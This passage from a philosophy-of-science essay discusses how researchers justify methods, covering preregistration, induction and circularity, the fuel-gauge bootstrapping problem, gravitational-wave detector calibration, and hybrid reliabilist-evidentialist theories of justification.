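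Accepting the likelihood principle doesn't justify most of these practices. A Bayesian can ignore why a researcher stopped collecting data, but if the researcher measured two outcomes and reported one, her readers don't have all her data. They have to consider how probable it was that she would report this outcome, which depends on how she chose it. Bayesians and frequentists can therefore agree that selective reporting is misleading.

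They disagree more when the researcher reports everything. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, describes 20 coin tosses that include 17 heads, with no more than five in a row. The p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair is below 0.5% if we count heads, but about 25% if we use the longest run of heads. A Bayesian can use the probability of the whole series, but a frequentist has to choose a measure, and if she chooses after seeing the tosses, neither figure gives the rate at which her procedure errs.

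### Preregistration

To limit this flexibility, many researchers now *preregister* their studies by depositing a dated plan before they collect or analyse the data. In a *Registered Report*, a journal reviews the plan and, before anyone knows the results, decides whether to publish the study.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the standard papers. Even if every hypothesis in the standard papers were true, the studies would have needed 96% power to get that many positive results without bias. Many negative results must therefore have stayed unpublished or become positive through flexible analysis.

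Scheel and colleagues call it plausible that Registered Reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both. The comparison can't support a stronger conclusion or show how much each contributed, because nobody assigned researchers to a format, and some may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt.

Externalists and internalists can both see value in preregistration. If a researcher commits to one analysis, her error rate is more likely to stay near 5%, which makes her method more reliable. Her readers also get a reason to trust the result, because they can compare what she did with what she planned. Rubin gives the example of someone who plans three tests, each at the 5% level, and reports only the one that succeeds. The probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so the minimum severity falls from 0.95 to 0.86. Readers can't work this out from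 the paper alone; they need the plan.

A researcher can get one of these two benefits without the other. If she writes her plan in a private notebook and keeps to it, her method is just as reliable as if she had registered the plan, but her readers have no way to know that. This is one reason preregistration is more useful to a scientific community than to a disciplined researcher working alone.

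Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject a strong and a weak case for preregistration. The strong case is that it solves statistical problems, such as the inflated error rate from running several tests. The weak case is that it encourages researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. They reply that how much we can learn from a test depends on how well its statistical model matches the theory, and that writing a plan won't improve a poor match or produce a better theory.

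Critics of preregistration are right that a researcher can preregister a worthless test. But it would have helped with the Beatles experiment. If Simmons and colleagues had committed to one analysis in advance, they would probably not have found that the song made people younger. Daniël Lakens, who defends preregistration, notes in slides from February 2025 that some critics think good theories make the statistical problems irrelevant, while others object for the opposite reason. This disagreement doesn't refute either group, but it means their objections don't form a single case against preregistration.

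Rubin's first objection is that preregistration helps people assess severity only in Mayo's sense. Karl Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the severity is 8, even if the researcher secretly tried ten other hypotheses first. On Popper's view, other scientists can criticise the published test without knowing why the researcher chose it.

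Rubin adds, correctly, that tests of other hypotheses are irrelevant to the error rate for an inference about one hypothesis. If someone tests 20 false hypotheses, each still has only a 5% chance of passing. But the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and when that happens, a reader who believes whatever the researcher reports will believe only false positives. So a reliabilist has to decide whether to measure the reliability of the test or of the reader's trust in published results, which is the generality problem again. Rubin's argument is also weaker for the Beatles experiment, because all the analyses bore on the same claim. Critics would reject that claim because it is absurd, but they might well accept a plausible falsehood that passed in the same way.

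The second objection applies to Mayo's kind of severity too. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (Nosek et al., 2019) argues that preregistration makes findings more credible by reducing unnoticed flexibility, but also calls it "a plan, not a prison". Researchers may depart from the plan if, for example, the data show that an assumption behind the test is false. Rubin replies that if such a study were repeated many times, different samples would prompt different departures, and nobody knows how many. The error rate would rise by an unknown amount, so readers could assess the test's severity no better than if the researcher had never registered a plan.

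Rubin is right that a researcher who allows herself such changes can't keep quoting the original 5%. But readers who have the plan can still see what she changed and ask whether the planned analysis would have given the same answer. If she reports both analyses and they agree, her departure from the plan gives readers little reason to doubt the result. If the analyses disagree, readers at least know that the conclusion depends on a choice she made after seeing the data.

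## Can a method be shown to be reliable without relying on it?

Reporting two analyses helps readers only if they have reason to trust the methods behind them. People usually trust a method because of its record. But a record covers past uses, and researchers want to rely on the method in future ones. They need induction to infer future reliability from past reliability, and someone can then ask how they know that induction is reliable.

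### Hume's problem and the externalist answer

David Hume raised this question in 1739. Bread has nourished us so far, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. Hume thought that such inferences presuppose that nature is uniform, meaning that cases we haven't observed resemble those we have. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. Inductive inferences presuppose that nature is uniform.
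2. Pure reasoning can't establish this, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change.
3. Experience can't establish it without circularity, because any argument from experience presupposes it.
4. So there is no good argument that nature is uniform.
5. If there is no good argument for what an inference presupposes, the inference isn't justified.
6. So inductive inferences aren't justified.

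Externalists such as James Van Cleve (1984) and David Papineau (1992) reject the fifth step. If induction is reliable, they say, it leads from justified premises to justified conclusions even if the person using it cannot defend it. She can even use it to learn that it is reliable, by inferring from the success of most past inductions that most inductions succeed.

Using induction to argue that induction is reliable seems circular. In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, Papineau answers by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is among its premises, and *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. A premise-circular argument is useless because anyone who accepts its premises already accepts its conclusion. The argument for induction is only rule-circular, since its premises concern past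 inductions and its conclusion concerns all inductions. Papineau points out that the argument for deduction is also rule-circular, since logicians use deduction to prove that deductive rules never lead from truth to falsehood.

A rule-circular argument can also support an absurd rule. A counter-inductivist, for example, expects that whatever has usually happened will not happen next time. When we tell him that his predictions have nearly always failed, he concludes that the next one will succeed. Papineau accepts this, and also that the argument for induction won't persuade anyone who doesn't already reason inductively. He offers the argument only to people who already reason that way and have found nothing wrong with doing so, and says that it is "not supposed to do very much".

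Internalists remain dissatisfied because each of these reasoners can use his own rule to conclude that it is reliable. Only one of the rules works, and neither reasoner can establish which one without using his own. Externalists can reply that one reasoner is justified precisely because his rule works. This reply is consistent, but it wouldn't help someone who was wondering which rule to follow.

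Papineau's account is more useful for ordinary science, where researchers seldom just count instances. To find the cause of chickenpox, he says, they compared the viruses present in people with and without the disease, and were left with a herpes virus. This method works only if a virus causes chickenpox. They might support that assumption with the more general claim that viruses cause all infectious diseases that antibiotics don't cure, and support that claim by ruling out other kinds of cause. (The general claim is false as stated, since fungi and parasites also cause such diseases, so careless reasoning of this kind could go wrong.) Papineau expects this chain of support to continue up to basic physics, where researchers may have to rely on a preference for theories with a certain kind of simplicity to defend that same preference. If he is right, researchers can usually defend one method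 with another, and have to argue in a circle only for the most general methods.

### Alston on epistemic circularity

The circularity can also come from the premises. Suppose you look out of the kitchen window and believe that there is a goldfinch outside. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could check such beliefs to show that perception is reliable. Another person could look out of the window or at a photograph, but both checks rely on perception. Alston calls an argument for a source's reliability *epistemically circular* if we must in practice trust that source to accept the premises. He calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability is epistemically circular, and finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

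Alston argues that epistemic circularity doesn't prevent such an argument from justifying its conclusion. Suppose people are justified in believing what they see unless they have reason not to. Then they don't first need a justified belief that perception is reliable, so they can be justified in believing the premises and infer from them that perception is reliable. If they did need that belief first, Alston argues, then by the same reasoning they would also need a further belief that seeing something and believing perception to be reliable are together a reliable basis for belief, and so on without end.

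He does think the circularity limits what the argument can do. The argument can't rationally convince anyone who truly distrusts perception. It also can't provide what he calls full reflective justification, in which a person shows that she is justified in every premise she uses. If she keeps justifying her premises, she will eventually need the premise that she is justified in trusting perception, which is what she set out to show.

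According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston later added that a crystal-ball gazer could argue in the same way. If crystal balls are reliable, the gazer can show that they are by using them to check their own record. Fumerton thinks this kind of reasoning discredits externalism altogether: "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" It is hard to know how much weight to give that reaction, because perception, unlike an ordinary instrument, has no alternative.

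### The fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, although she has no information about whether it is. When she sees the needle point to "full", she believes both that it points to "full" and that the tank is full. She concludes from these beliefs that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, without ever checking the tank in another way, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

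Every step seems to satisfy reliabilism. Her beliefs about the tank are justified because the gauge is reliable, her beliefs about the needle are justified because her eyesight is reliable, and the reasoning that follows is deduction and ordinary induction. Yet she has plainly learned nothing about the gauge. Philosophers call this procedure *bootstrapping*, and Vogel concluded that any theory that allows it is wrong.

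Arithmetic helps explain what is wrong. Suppose Roxanne records 20 readings. Because she takes her belief about the tank from the needle, the two will agree 20 times however bad the gauge is. Now suppose that she instead compares each reading with an accurate independent check, such as a clean dipstick. If the gauge is right half the time and its errors are independent, the probability of 20 agreements is

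(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

| How often the gauge is right | Probability of 20 agreements using the gauge alone | Probability of 20 agreements with an accurate check |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 100% |
| 95% of the time | 100% | 36% |
| 90% of the time | 100% | 12% |
| Half the time | 100% | about one in a million |

The difference matters to both Bayesians and frequentists. Suppose Roxanne initially thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the gauge is always right, and otherwise expects it to be right half the time. If it matches the dipstick twenty times, her credence that it is always right should rise to about 99.9%. Comparing the gauge with itself twenty times should leave her credence at one in 1,000, because the readings were certain to match on either hypothesis. For the same reason, bootstrapping has no severity in Mayo's sense.

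### What a real test requires

A test of a method must therefore be likely to give a different result if the method is unreliable. John Stuart Mill, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, made a similar demand of generalisations. Before we conclude that something is always true because we know of no exceptions, we need reason to believe that we would have known of any that existed.

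How much a test shows depends on which faults it could detect. Twenty matches in a row practically rule out a gauge that is right half the time, but a gauge that is right 90% of the time would pass the same test about one time in eight. Roxanne would need 29 matches in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

The check also has to be independent of the method. Suppose she checks the gauge against the car's estimate of its remaining range, and there is a 1% chance that both use the same faulty sensor. A gauge that is right half the time would then match the estimate 20 times with a probability of about 1%, which is about ten thousand times higher than before. So a small doubt about independence can matter much more than the number of matches.

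The test should also cover the conditions in which she will use the gauge. If she dips the tank only after filling up, a needle stuck on "full" will pass every time. For the same reason, the second laboratory's staff couldn't learn from their successful calibration how the assay would perform once the reagent had degraded.

The dipstick also has to be accurate, and one can ask how she knows it is. She could test it by pouring in measured amounts of fuel, but then the marks on the measuring can have to be in the right places, and eventually someone has to rely on looking. So she can't escape Alston's circle about perception, but she can escape the circle about the gauge, because none of these checks depends on the gauge working.

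A method can even provide part of its own test. If the gauge jumped from "full" to "empty" and back while the car was parked, Roxanne would have reason to distrust it, given what she knows about parked cars. Goldman similarly argued that vision would give us many inconsistent beliefs if it were unreliable at random. Repeated readings can therefore expose erratic errors, but a gauge that always reads a quarter-tank too high would still give consistent readings.

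### Repairs to reliabilism

One way to rule out bootstrapping is to forbid investigations whose results can't count against the claim being tested. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls these "no-lose" investigations and argues that an epistemological theory shouldn't permit them. Others argue that Roxanne's belief that the gauge is reliable can't be knowledge because it is insensitive, meaning that she would hold it even if it were false. But sensitivity seems too strict as a general condition on knowledge. You can know that the ice you left in the sun this morning has melted, even though you would still believe this if the ice had somehow stayed frozen.

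*Proper bootstrapping* (2013) defends a more modest restriction, drawing on an older debate about how scientists test theories. Scientists often use part of a theory to calculate the quantities with which they test it. Clark Glymour, who called this practice bootstrapping long before Vogel's example, allowed it as long as the data could have counted against the hypothesis. Roxanne's procedure fails this condition. A complete ban on using a method to assess itself would also exclude her procedure, but it would exclude much good science too.

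These proposals block Roxanne's reasoning at the last step, when she concludes that the gauge is reliable. It may be better to block it at the first step, when she trusts the gauge. Barnett argues that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. Goldman's 1986 theory would also block the first step, since trusting a gauge without any information about gauges is like picking a laboratory protocol from a pile without looking.

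*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* makes this an explicit condition. A belief is justified only if a reliable method produced it and the person has successfully tested that method against her other methods. The tests needn't be deliberate and she needn't remember them, so the theory is still externalist. Most drivers meet the testing requirement for their fuel gauge without trying, because they notice how much fuel they put in when the gauge reads a quarter, and would notice if they ran out with the needle on "full". Roxanne hasn't tested her gauge in any such way, so she isn't justified in believing that the tank is full, and her later reasoning has no justified premises about the tank.

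This repair is the most attractive one for research because it describes what laboratories do when they adopt an instrument, but it has two weaknesses. First, a baby's eyesight has passed no tests the first time she sees something, so her first perceptual beliefs would be unjustified. Second, if Roxanne did test the gauge years ago, her beliefs about the tank are now justified, and the condition lets her add support for the gauge's reliability by repeating her pointless routine. The theory therefore still needs a rule against tests that can't fail.

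### Do internalists face the same problem?

Internalists can easily handle Roxanne's case. She has no reason to think the needle's position indicates how much fuel there is, so her evidence doesn't support her belief about the tank. Anyone who agrees with Schechter that using an instrument requires an independently justified belief in its reliability will reach the same verdict.

But Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. In his example, which *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses, Cohen's son worries that a table in a furniture shop may be a white table under red lights. Cohen answers that it looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. This answer is no better if his son isn't worried and only wonders how his father knows.

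A calculation shows why it fails. Suppose 20% of the tables are red, 1% are white under red lights, and the rest look some other colour. When Cohen sees that a table looks red, the probability that it is red rises from 20% to 20/21, or about 95%. But the probability that it is white under red lights also rises, from 1% to 1/21, or almost 5%. How the table looks can't be his reason for dismissing the trick, because it makes the trick more likely. His reason must be something he already had, such as knowing that shops rarely light their tables this way.

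The example is a problem for phenomenal conservatives, who are internalists but think that a table's looking red can justify believing it is red without any prior view about the lighting. They can reply, as *Easy knowledge* (2005) does on behalf of basic knowledge generally, that we can explain what is wrong with Cohen's answer without giving up such knowledge. Perhaps the answer is just a bad thing to say to someone who is worried about the lights. But that explanation doesn't cover the son who isn't worried, or Roxanne, whom nobody has challenged.

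Internalists could require people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. But to know this, people would first have to know that some of the source's results are true. If they checked those results against another source, they would need to know that the second source was reliable too, and they would soon run out of sources. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and it threatens to leave us with no knowledge. Crispin Wright tries to avoid it by saying that we are entitled to trust perception without evidence, since nobody could inquire into anything otherwise. Critics reply that this makes trusting perception sensible in practice but gives no reason to think perception is accurate.

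So internalists have an advantage over simple reliabilism on instruments, which people can test in other ways, but not on basic sources. With basic sources, both sides have to let people start from something they haven't shown to be reliable. This makes Fumerton's objection less damaging to externalism in particular, though it doesn't make the circular arguments any better.

### The no-miracles argument

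Scientific realists face a similar problem when they defend inference to the best explanation. They say that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. Newman sets out the version that Richard Boyd and Stathis Psillos defend:

1. Science is remarkably successful in practice, for example at prediction.
2. The best explanation is that scientists' methods are reliable.
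3. These methods depend on background theories, which scientists accepted because of their success.
4. The best explanation of the methods' reliability is that those theories are approximately true.
5. So successful theories are approximately true.

Scientists reached these theories largely by inference to the best explanation, so realists conclude that this kind of inference is reliable. But they use the same kind of inference to reach that conclusion. Psillos replies that the argument is only rule-circular, and that reliability is an "objective property of the rule", which nobody has to establish before using the rule. Newman observes that realists need externalism to make this reply, but objects that they must then assume there could be a single rule of inference to the best explanation, which makes the argument premise-circular.

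Even if realists can answer the charge of circularity, we can still ask, as with the fuel gauge, whether science would look any different if inference to the best explanation were unreliable. Bas van Fraassen has argued that scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the surviving theories would be successful whether or not they were true. New predictions are better evidence because they can fail and people can check them by looking. But a theory can pass such a test and still be partly false, as the wave theory of light was when it correctly predicted the bright spot.

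A better test is to find cases in which scientists inferred something unseen and later looked for it in another way. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. In 1859 he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way. Astronomers searched for that planet for decades, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein explained the oddity in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Two cases can't show how often such inferences succeed, but realists who collected more such cases would have evidence that doesn't depend on the inference they are defending. This test isn't available for objects that scientists can detect only by assuming the theory in question, and there the no-miracles argument does little more than show that the realist's position is consistent.

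### Calibrating a gravitational-wave detector

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium cylinders that should vibrate slightly when a wave passes. Other groups built similar detectors and found no waves. The sociologist Harry Collins later argued that the physicists were caught in a circle, which he called the *experimenters' regress*. To find out whether a detector worked, they had to know whether there were waves for it to detect, but finding that out required a working detector.

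Weber's critics could partly avoid this circularity by sending pulses of known energy into their cylinders and checking whether the pulses showed up in the output. This test didn't require them to know whether gravitational waves were reaching the earth, and a poor detector would have missed the pulses. Their way of processing the signal picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might have a different form from the pulses, in which case his method might do better. The objection was reasonable, because a calibration shows only how well a method detects signals like the ones used in it. The critics responded by applying his method to their own data, and still found no waves.

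Weber also reported that one of his detectors had repeatedly vibrated at the same moments as another group's. But he had misread the times on the other group's recordings, and the vibrations he had matched were more than four hours apart. His analysis had found coincidences that no passing wave could have caused, so those it had found between his own detectors were much weaker evidence than they had seemed.

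## How can data be reasons while methods confer justification?

Weber could show other physicists his recordings and point to the vibrations he took for gravitational waves. His critics doubted that his way of processing such recordings could distinguish waves from noise. A researcher plausibly needs both data she can point to and a reliable method, and hybrid views require both for justification. The data are her reasons, and the method makes conclusions drawn from such data likely to be true.

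### Alston's accessible grounds

Alston's "An Internalist Externalism" (1988) is the model for these views. Alston held that a justified belief must have an adequate ground, one that makes the belief objectively likely to be true. The ground may be an experience or another belief. The believer must be able to become aware of the ground by reflection, but need not be able to tell whether it is adequate.

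Alston thought that our idea of justification grew out of the practice of challenging one another's beliefs and answering the challenges. Someone who couldn't become aware of the grounds for her beliefs couldn't take part, so he required grounds to be accessible. But he thought requiring access to their adequacy as well would be far too demanding, since few people have any idea how well their grounds indicate the truth. Requiring a justified belief that the ground is adequate would also lead to a regress like the one in Bergmann's dilemma.

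In research, the data are the ground for a conclusion, and the method determines whether that ground is adequate. Guillaume Rochefort-Maranda draws a similar distinction, which *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing, Epistemic Reliability and Pragmatic Value-Laden Asymmetric Error Risks* (2021) adopts. The strength of a result's support for a hypothesis depends on what the instrument shows, but the credibility of that support does not. Suppose an assay of well water gives readings that vary around the true concentration with a standard deviation of 2 micrograms per litre, and the legal limit is 10. A reading of 42 supports the conclusion that the water is over the limit much better than a reading of 11 does, because a well exactly at the limit would give 11 or more about 31% of the time. But the assay is equally trustworthy whichever reading it gives, so a laboratory can validate it before testing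 any wells.

### Comesaña's evidentialist reliabilism

Evidentialist reliabilism, which Comesaña developed in papers from 2006 to 2010, puts evidence in the place of Alston's grounds. Comesaña, in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, restates the theory and then revises it. In the original version, a person's belief that *p* is justified if and only if

1. she has evidence *E*;
2. she bases her belief that *p* on *E*;
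3. believing *p* on the basis of *E* is a reliable type of process; and
4. she has no more inclusive body of evidence *E′* such that believing *p* on the basis of *E′* is an unreliable type.

The first clause excludes Norman the clairvoyant, who has no evidence about where the President is. The second excludes people like Ditka, who have good evidence but believe out of wishful thinking. Without the second clause, the remaining clauses define propositional justification. The third makes the theory reliabilist. It also answers the generality problem by specifying a type of process, though Lyons and others think the types are too narrow.

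The fourth clause handles defeaters. In Comesaña's example, someone believes that Fred is older than nine because Fred has grey hair. If the believer also knows that Fred has a condition that can turn hair grey early, the grey hair is no longer enough to justify the belief. If the believer knows that Fred goes to college as well, the belief can be justified again, but only if the believer takes all three facts into account.

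To apply the third clause, we need a measure of reliability. Comesaña, following Alston, used the probability of *p* given *E*, which has to reach some threshold. He now thinks everything depends on the kind of probability used. Suppose it is a real-world frequency, and that 80% of leaves with a certain shape come from oaks. A man who knows nothing about trees sees such a leaf and, because of its shape, happens to become 80% confident that it is an oak leaf. His credence matches the frequency only by luck, and Comesaña denies that it is justified. He thinks such examples also refute the theories of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew.

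One could reply that the man doesn't base his credence on the shape, because he doesn't appreciate what the shape indicates. But if he just happened to think that 80% of such leaves come from oaks, his credence still wouldn't be justified. His appreciation would itself have to be justified, which leads to another regress. The regress could end with evidence that justifies a belief even though the believer doesn't appreciate what it indicates, but then the original objection returns. Or it could end with an appreciation that is justified without evidence, which these theories don't allow.

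Comesaña therefore replaces frequencies with *evidential probability*, which measures how confident it is rational to be in a claim given some evidence. Unlike a frequency, it is the same in every possible world. The shape of the leaf alone doesn't make "oak" 80% probable in this sense, so the man's credence is unjustified. Comesaña admits that the theory gives up Goldman's aim of explaining justification without notions such as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes that aim as a major motivation for reliabilism.

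He also denies that it is a form of evidentialism. When someone sees a snowball in front of her, her experience gives her the proposition that there is a snowball there, which she can use as evidence. She doesn't infer this proposition from any evidence, so some of her justified beliefs aren't based on evidence. But the conclusions she reaches from her evidence don't become evidence themselves. If her evidence makes *p* 90% probable, *p* makes *q* 90% probable, and *q* is false whenever *p* is false, she should be only 81% confident of *q*. This is a useful warning for researchers who build on a published result as though it were certain.

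### Goldman's synthesis

Evidentialist reliabilism has trouble with people who reach the credence their evidence supports, but in the wrong way. In *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism?*, Goldman describes Shirley and Madeleine, who have the same evidence, which supports a hypothesis to degree 0.45. Madeleine, an expert on such matters, works this out and adopts a credence of 0.45. Shirley, who is very bad at judging how strongly evidence supports anything, makes a wild guess and also adopts 0.45.

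Goldman concludes that justification has two dimensions: how well an attitude fits the evidence and how reliable the process behind it is. Shirley does as well as Madeleine on the first and much worse on the second. Comesaña could say that a wild guess isn't based on the evidence, but he would then need an account of basing that explains why. Goldman's second dimension looks like part of such an account.

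Goldman extends the idea to perception. An expert and a novice bird watcher may have the same visual experience, so the same belief fits what each of them sees. But the expert matches what she sees to a stored model of the species, which is a reliable process, while the novice guesses. On his view, a belief based on experience is fully justified only if it fits the experience and is formed by a reliable process.

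Goldman wants the evidential condition because processes alone don't explain every defeater. Sidney read this morning that it would be sunny all afternoon, and he still believes that it is sunny while he walks through a rainstorm. The rain removes his justification. But no process he used took the rain as an input, since he ignored it. Goldman's 1979 theory could appeal to an available process that Sidney didn't use. It is simpler to say, as Goldman now does, that the experience of rain is evidence Sidney has.

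Ernest Sosa separates similar requirements into two levels of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* needs only a true belief that comes from a reliable ability. *Reflective knowledge* also needs some understanding of where the belief comes from and why that source can be trusted. A technician who reads an assay competently may have animal knowledge, and a chemist who can also explain why the assay works has both. This distinction lets us accept that the technician knows something, but it doesn't tell us which level a published result needs.

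### Four amateur archaeologists

To compare these theories, imagine four amateur archaeologists who each find an ancient hearth and send some charcoal from it to a different laboratory for dating. Each gets a report that the charcoal is 3,000 years old, believes it, and is right. Ana and Ben have good reasons to trust their laboratories, because they have read that each did well in a blind test on samples of known age. Cleo and Dan chose theirs because they liked the logo, and have no idea how often such laboratories are right. Ana's and Cleo's laboratories are reliable. Ben's and Dan's now mix up most of their customers' samples, and each dated another customer's sample by mistake, which happened to be the same age as the charcoal Ben or Dan had sent.

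The table shows who is justified on six views. The *strict hybrid* requires both good reasons to trust the method and a method that is in fact reliable. Hallam (2016), in *Virtue, Evidence, and Epistemic Justification*, holds that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence, and that reliable methods of gathering evidence can only make it *more* justified.

| View | Ana: good reasons, reliable method | Ben: good reasons, unreliable method | Cleo: poor reasons, reliable method | Dan: poor reasons, unreliable method |
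|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalist evidentialism | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Process reliabilism, counting the laboratory as part of the process | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Alston's hybrid | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Comesaña's revised hybrid | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hallam's hybrid | Yes | Yes, but less than Ana | No | No |
| Strict hybrid | Yes | No | No | No |

(Internalists who think we may believe what we are told without evidence that the source is reliable would count Cleo and Dan as justified too.)

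Alston's hybrid agrees with process reliabilism in all four cases. Everyone here has an accessible ground, the report, and Alston doesn't require them to have reasons to think it is adequate. His requirement of a ground matters for Norman, who has none, but it rarely matters for researchers, who nearly always have data. Comesaña's revised hybrid agrees with evidentialism because Ana and Ben have the same evidence, and evidential probability doesn't depend on what happens at a laboratory. In a survey of reliabilism, Beddor says that combining it with elements of rival views such as evidentialism is a promising way to overcome its problems. But neither of these hybrids keeps the strengths of both sides. Alston's still implies that Cleo is justified, and Comesaña's gives up the connection to actual reliability.

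Goldman's synthesis is harder to classify. He suggests that something is evidence for a claim only if it reliably indicates that the claim is true, as an instrument reading might. By that standard, Ben's report isn't evidence about his hearth. Cleo's is, but she trusts it for a reason that would lead her to bad laboratories as easily as good ones. Goldman would then agree with the strict hybrid. But he also allows mental states to count as evidence if states *of their kind* are reliable indicators. Reports from laboratories that pass blind tests are usually right, so Ben may be justified. The generality problem therefore also arises for Goldman's definition of evidence.

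The strict hybrid therefore comes closest to the idea that data serve as reasons and methods confer justification, and that neither can play the other's role. It is also the most demanding view, and it needs an account of what counts as a good reason to trust a method.

### Claims about evidence that scientists can defend

Staley and Cobb approach the problem from scientific practice, concentrating on Mayo's theory because it treats evidence as thoroughly objective yet draws heavily on how scientists work. On that theory, data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, which is a test the claim would probably have failed if it were false. Justification in science therefore has an externalist side, because a test's severity depends on how the apparatus and procedure would behave, not on anyone's opinion. Ben can be wrong to think that his report is evidence, however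 carefully he has thought about it.

But it leaves open when a scientist is justified in saying that her data are evidence. She must be able to defend that claim against the ways it might be mistaken, using only what she and her colleagues know. Staley and Cobb conclude that scientific justification has internalist features too, although the usual terms of the debate don't quite fit them. Epistemologists normally ask what is internal to one person's mind, whereas a scientist defending a result can cite somebody else's calibration.

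Staley (2004) develops this internalist side in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* with the concept of security. Staley distinguishes the *strength* of evidence, or how strongly the data indicate that a hypothesis is correct, from the *security* of the claim that they are evidence, or how well that claim would hold up if an assumption failed. The five non-red marbles seemed to be fairly strong evidence that fewer than half the marbles in the urn were red. But the claim that they were evidence was insecure, because it depended on the assistant having stirred the urn.

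*Using Inferential Robustness to Establish the Security of an Evidence Claim* (Staley 2011) defines a claim about evidence as secure relative to an epistemic situation if it remains true in every scenario that is possible given what people in that situation know. Hardly any claim meets this standard, so researchers usually aim for partial security, against the errors they have most reason to worry about.

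This requires more than a low error probability in Lin's sense, which covers only worlds where the researcher's assumptions hold. Security also concerns worlds she can't rule out where those assumptions fail. Staley (2008), in *Two Ways to Rule out Error*, accordingly distinguishes using a reliable procedure from critically examining whether it is reliable in the case at hand, and describes two strategies for such an examination.

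One is *misspecification testing*, or testing the assumptions of a statistical model. Suppose the urn holds 100 marbles, each with its own number, and the researcher records the number of each marble she draws. If she draws the same marble five times in a row, she can be almost certain that nobody stirred the urn, since the chance of this happening with stirring is one in 100 million. She can use the numbers to judge whether the colours are worth analysing, though not to estimate how many marbles are red.

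Mayo and Spanos (2004) use the problem of spurious regression, in which standard tools indicate a strong relationship between two unrelated variables, to show why such tests matter. For example, a country's population and the price of its stamps may both rise for fifty years. Under a method that treats the years as independent observations, each year counts as fresh evidence that the two are connected. Mayo and Spanos argue that the usual checks are poor at detecting even obvious failures of this kind and encourage researchers to repair their models in fallacious ways.

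The other strategy is to use procedures that still work when an assumption fails, which statisticians study in *robustness theory*. Suppose five measurements of arsenic in a well should read 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, all below the limit of 10, but someone types 80 for one of the 8s. The average jumps from 8 to 22.4, so the well seems to be far over the limit. The median, or middle value, stays at 8, and it would remain between 7 and 9 even if two of the five readings were wildly wrong. But if the errors do follow a bell curve, a large study needs about 57% more measurements for the median to be as precise as the average. The median also gives no protection against a bad reagent that raises every reading, because it rises with them.

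By testing an assumption, researchers learn how much reason they have to believe it, while a robust procedure makes it matter less whether the assumption is true. Staley (2008), in *Securing Scientific Evidence*, adds that researchers can run several independent tests or weaken their conclusion, for instance by reporting only that a well is over the limit and not by how much. He compares a second test to an extra set of pilings under a bridge, which doesn't strengthen the first set but keeps the bridge standing if the first set gives way. Staley argues that reliability alone can't explain the value of such a back-up, since adding a second test doesn't make either test more reliable.

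Agreement between tests can still mislead. In one of Staley's examples, a particle should set off two detectors at almost the same moment, but the second is so noisy that it goes off half the time when no particle is there. Staley says its agreement with the first has no evidential value, which is slightly too strong, because the second detector is about twice as likely to go off when a particle is there. But a false claim would still pass this test half the time, so the test is nowhere near severe. In another example, both detectors rely on the same shielding, and unwanted particles get through it. Staley recommends blocking the particles of interest and checking that the agreement disappears. Physicists make a similar check numerically when they estimate systematic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to possible faults in their assumptions and equipment. In *Securing the Empirical Value of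 Measurement Results* (2016), Staley treats these estimates as a minimal way of asking how much a result would change if the assumptions were somewhat wrong.

Whether security is internal depends on what makes a scenario possible for someone. If the scenario only has to be consistent with what she justifiably believes, Ben's claim to have evidence could be secure but false. If it has to be consistent with what she *knows*, the actual world is always a possible scenario, since nobody knows anything false. A fully secure claim must then be true, so Ben's can't be fully secure while his laboratory is mixing up samples, and security is partly external. The first reading suits a theory of what scientists can defend, but the second better explains why they would want security.

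### Does the division of labour hold?

Even if data are reasons and methods confer justification, the two are not fully separate, because a method's track record is itself data. When Ana reads the results of the blind test, they become part of her reasons, along with the report on her charcoal. Staley calls such results *second-order evidence* because they indicate that some other fact is evidence for the hypothesis. He stresses that the distinction is between roles, not between kinds of fact. For example, if the blind test had included a piece of charcoal from Ana's hearth, the result would have been evidence about both the laboratory and the hearth.

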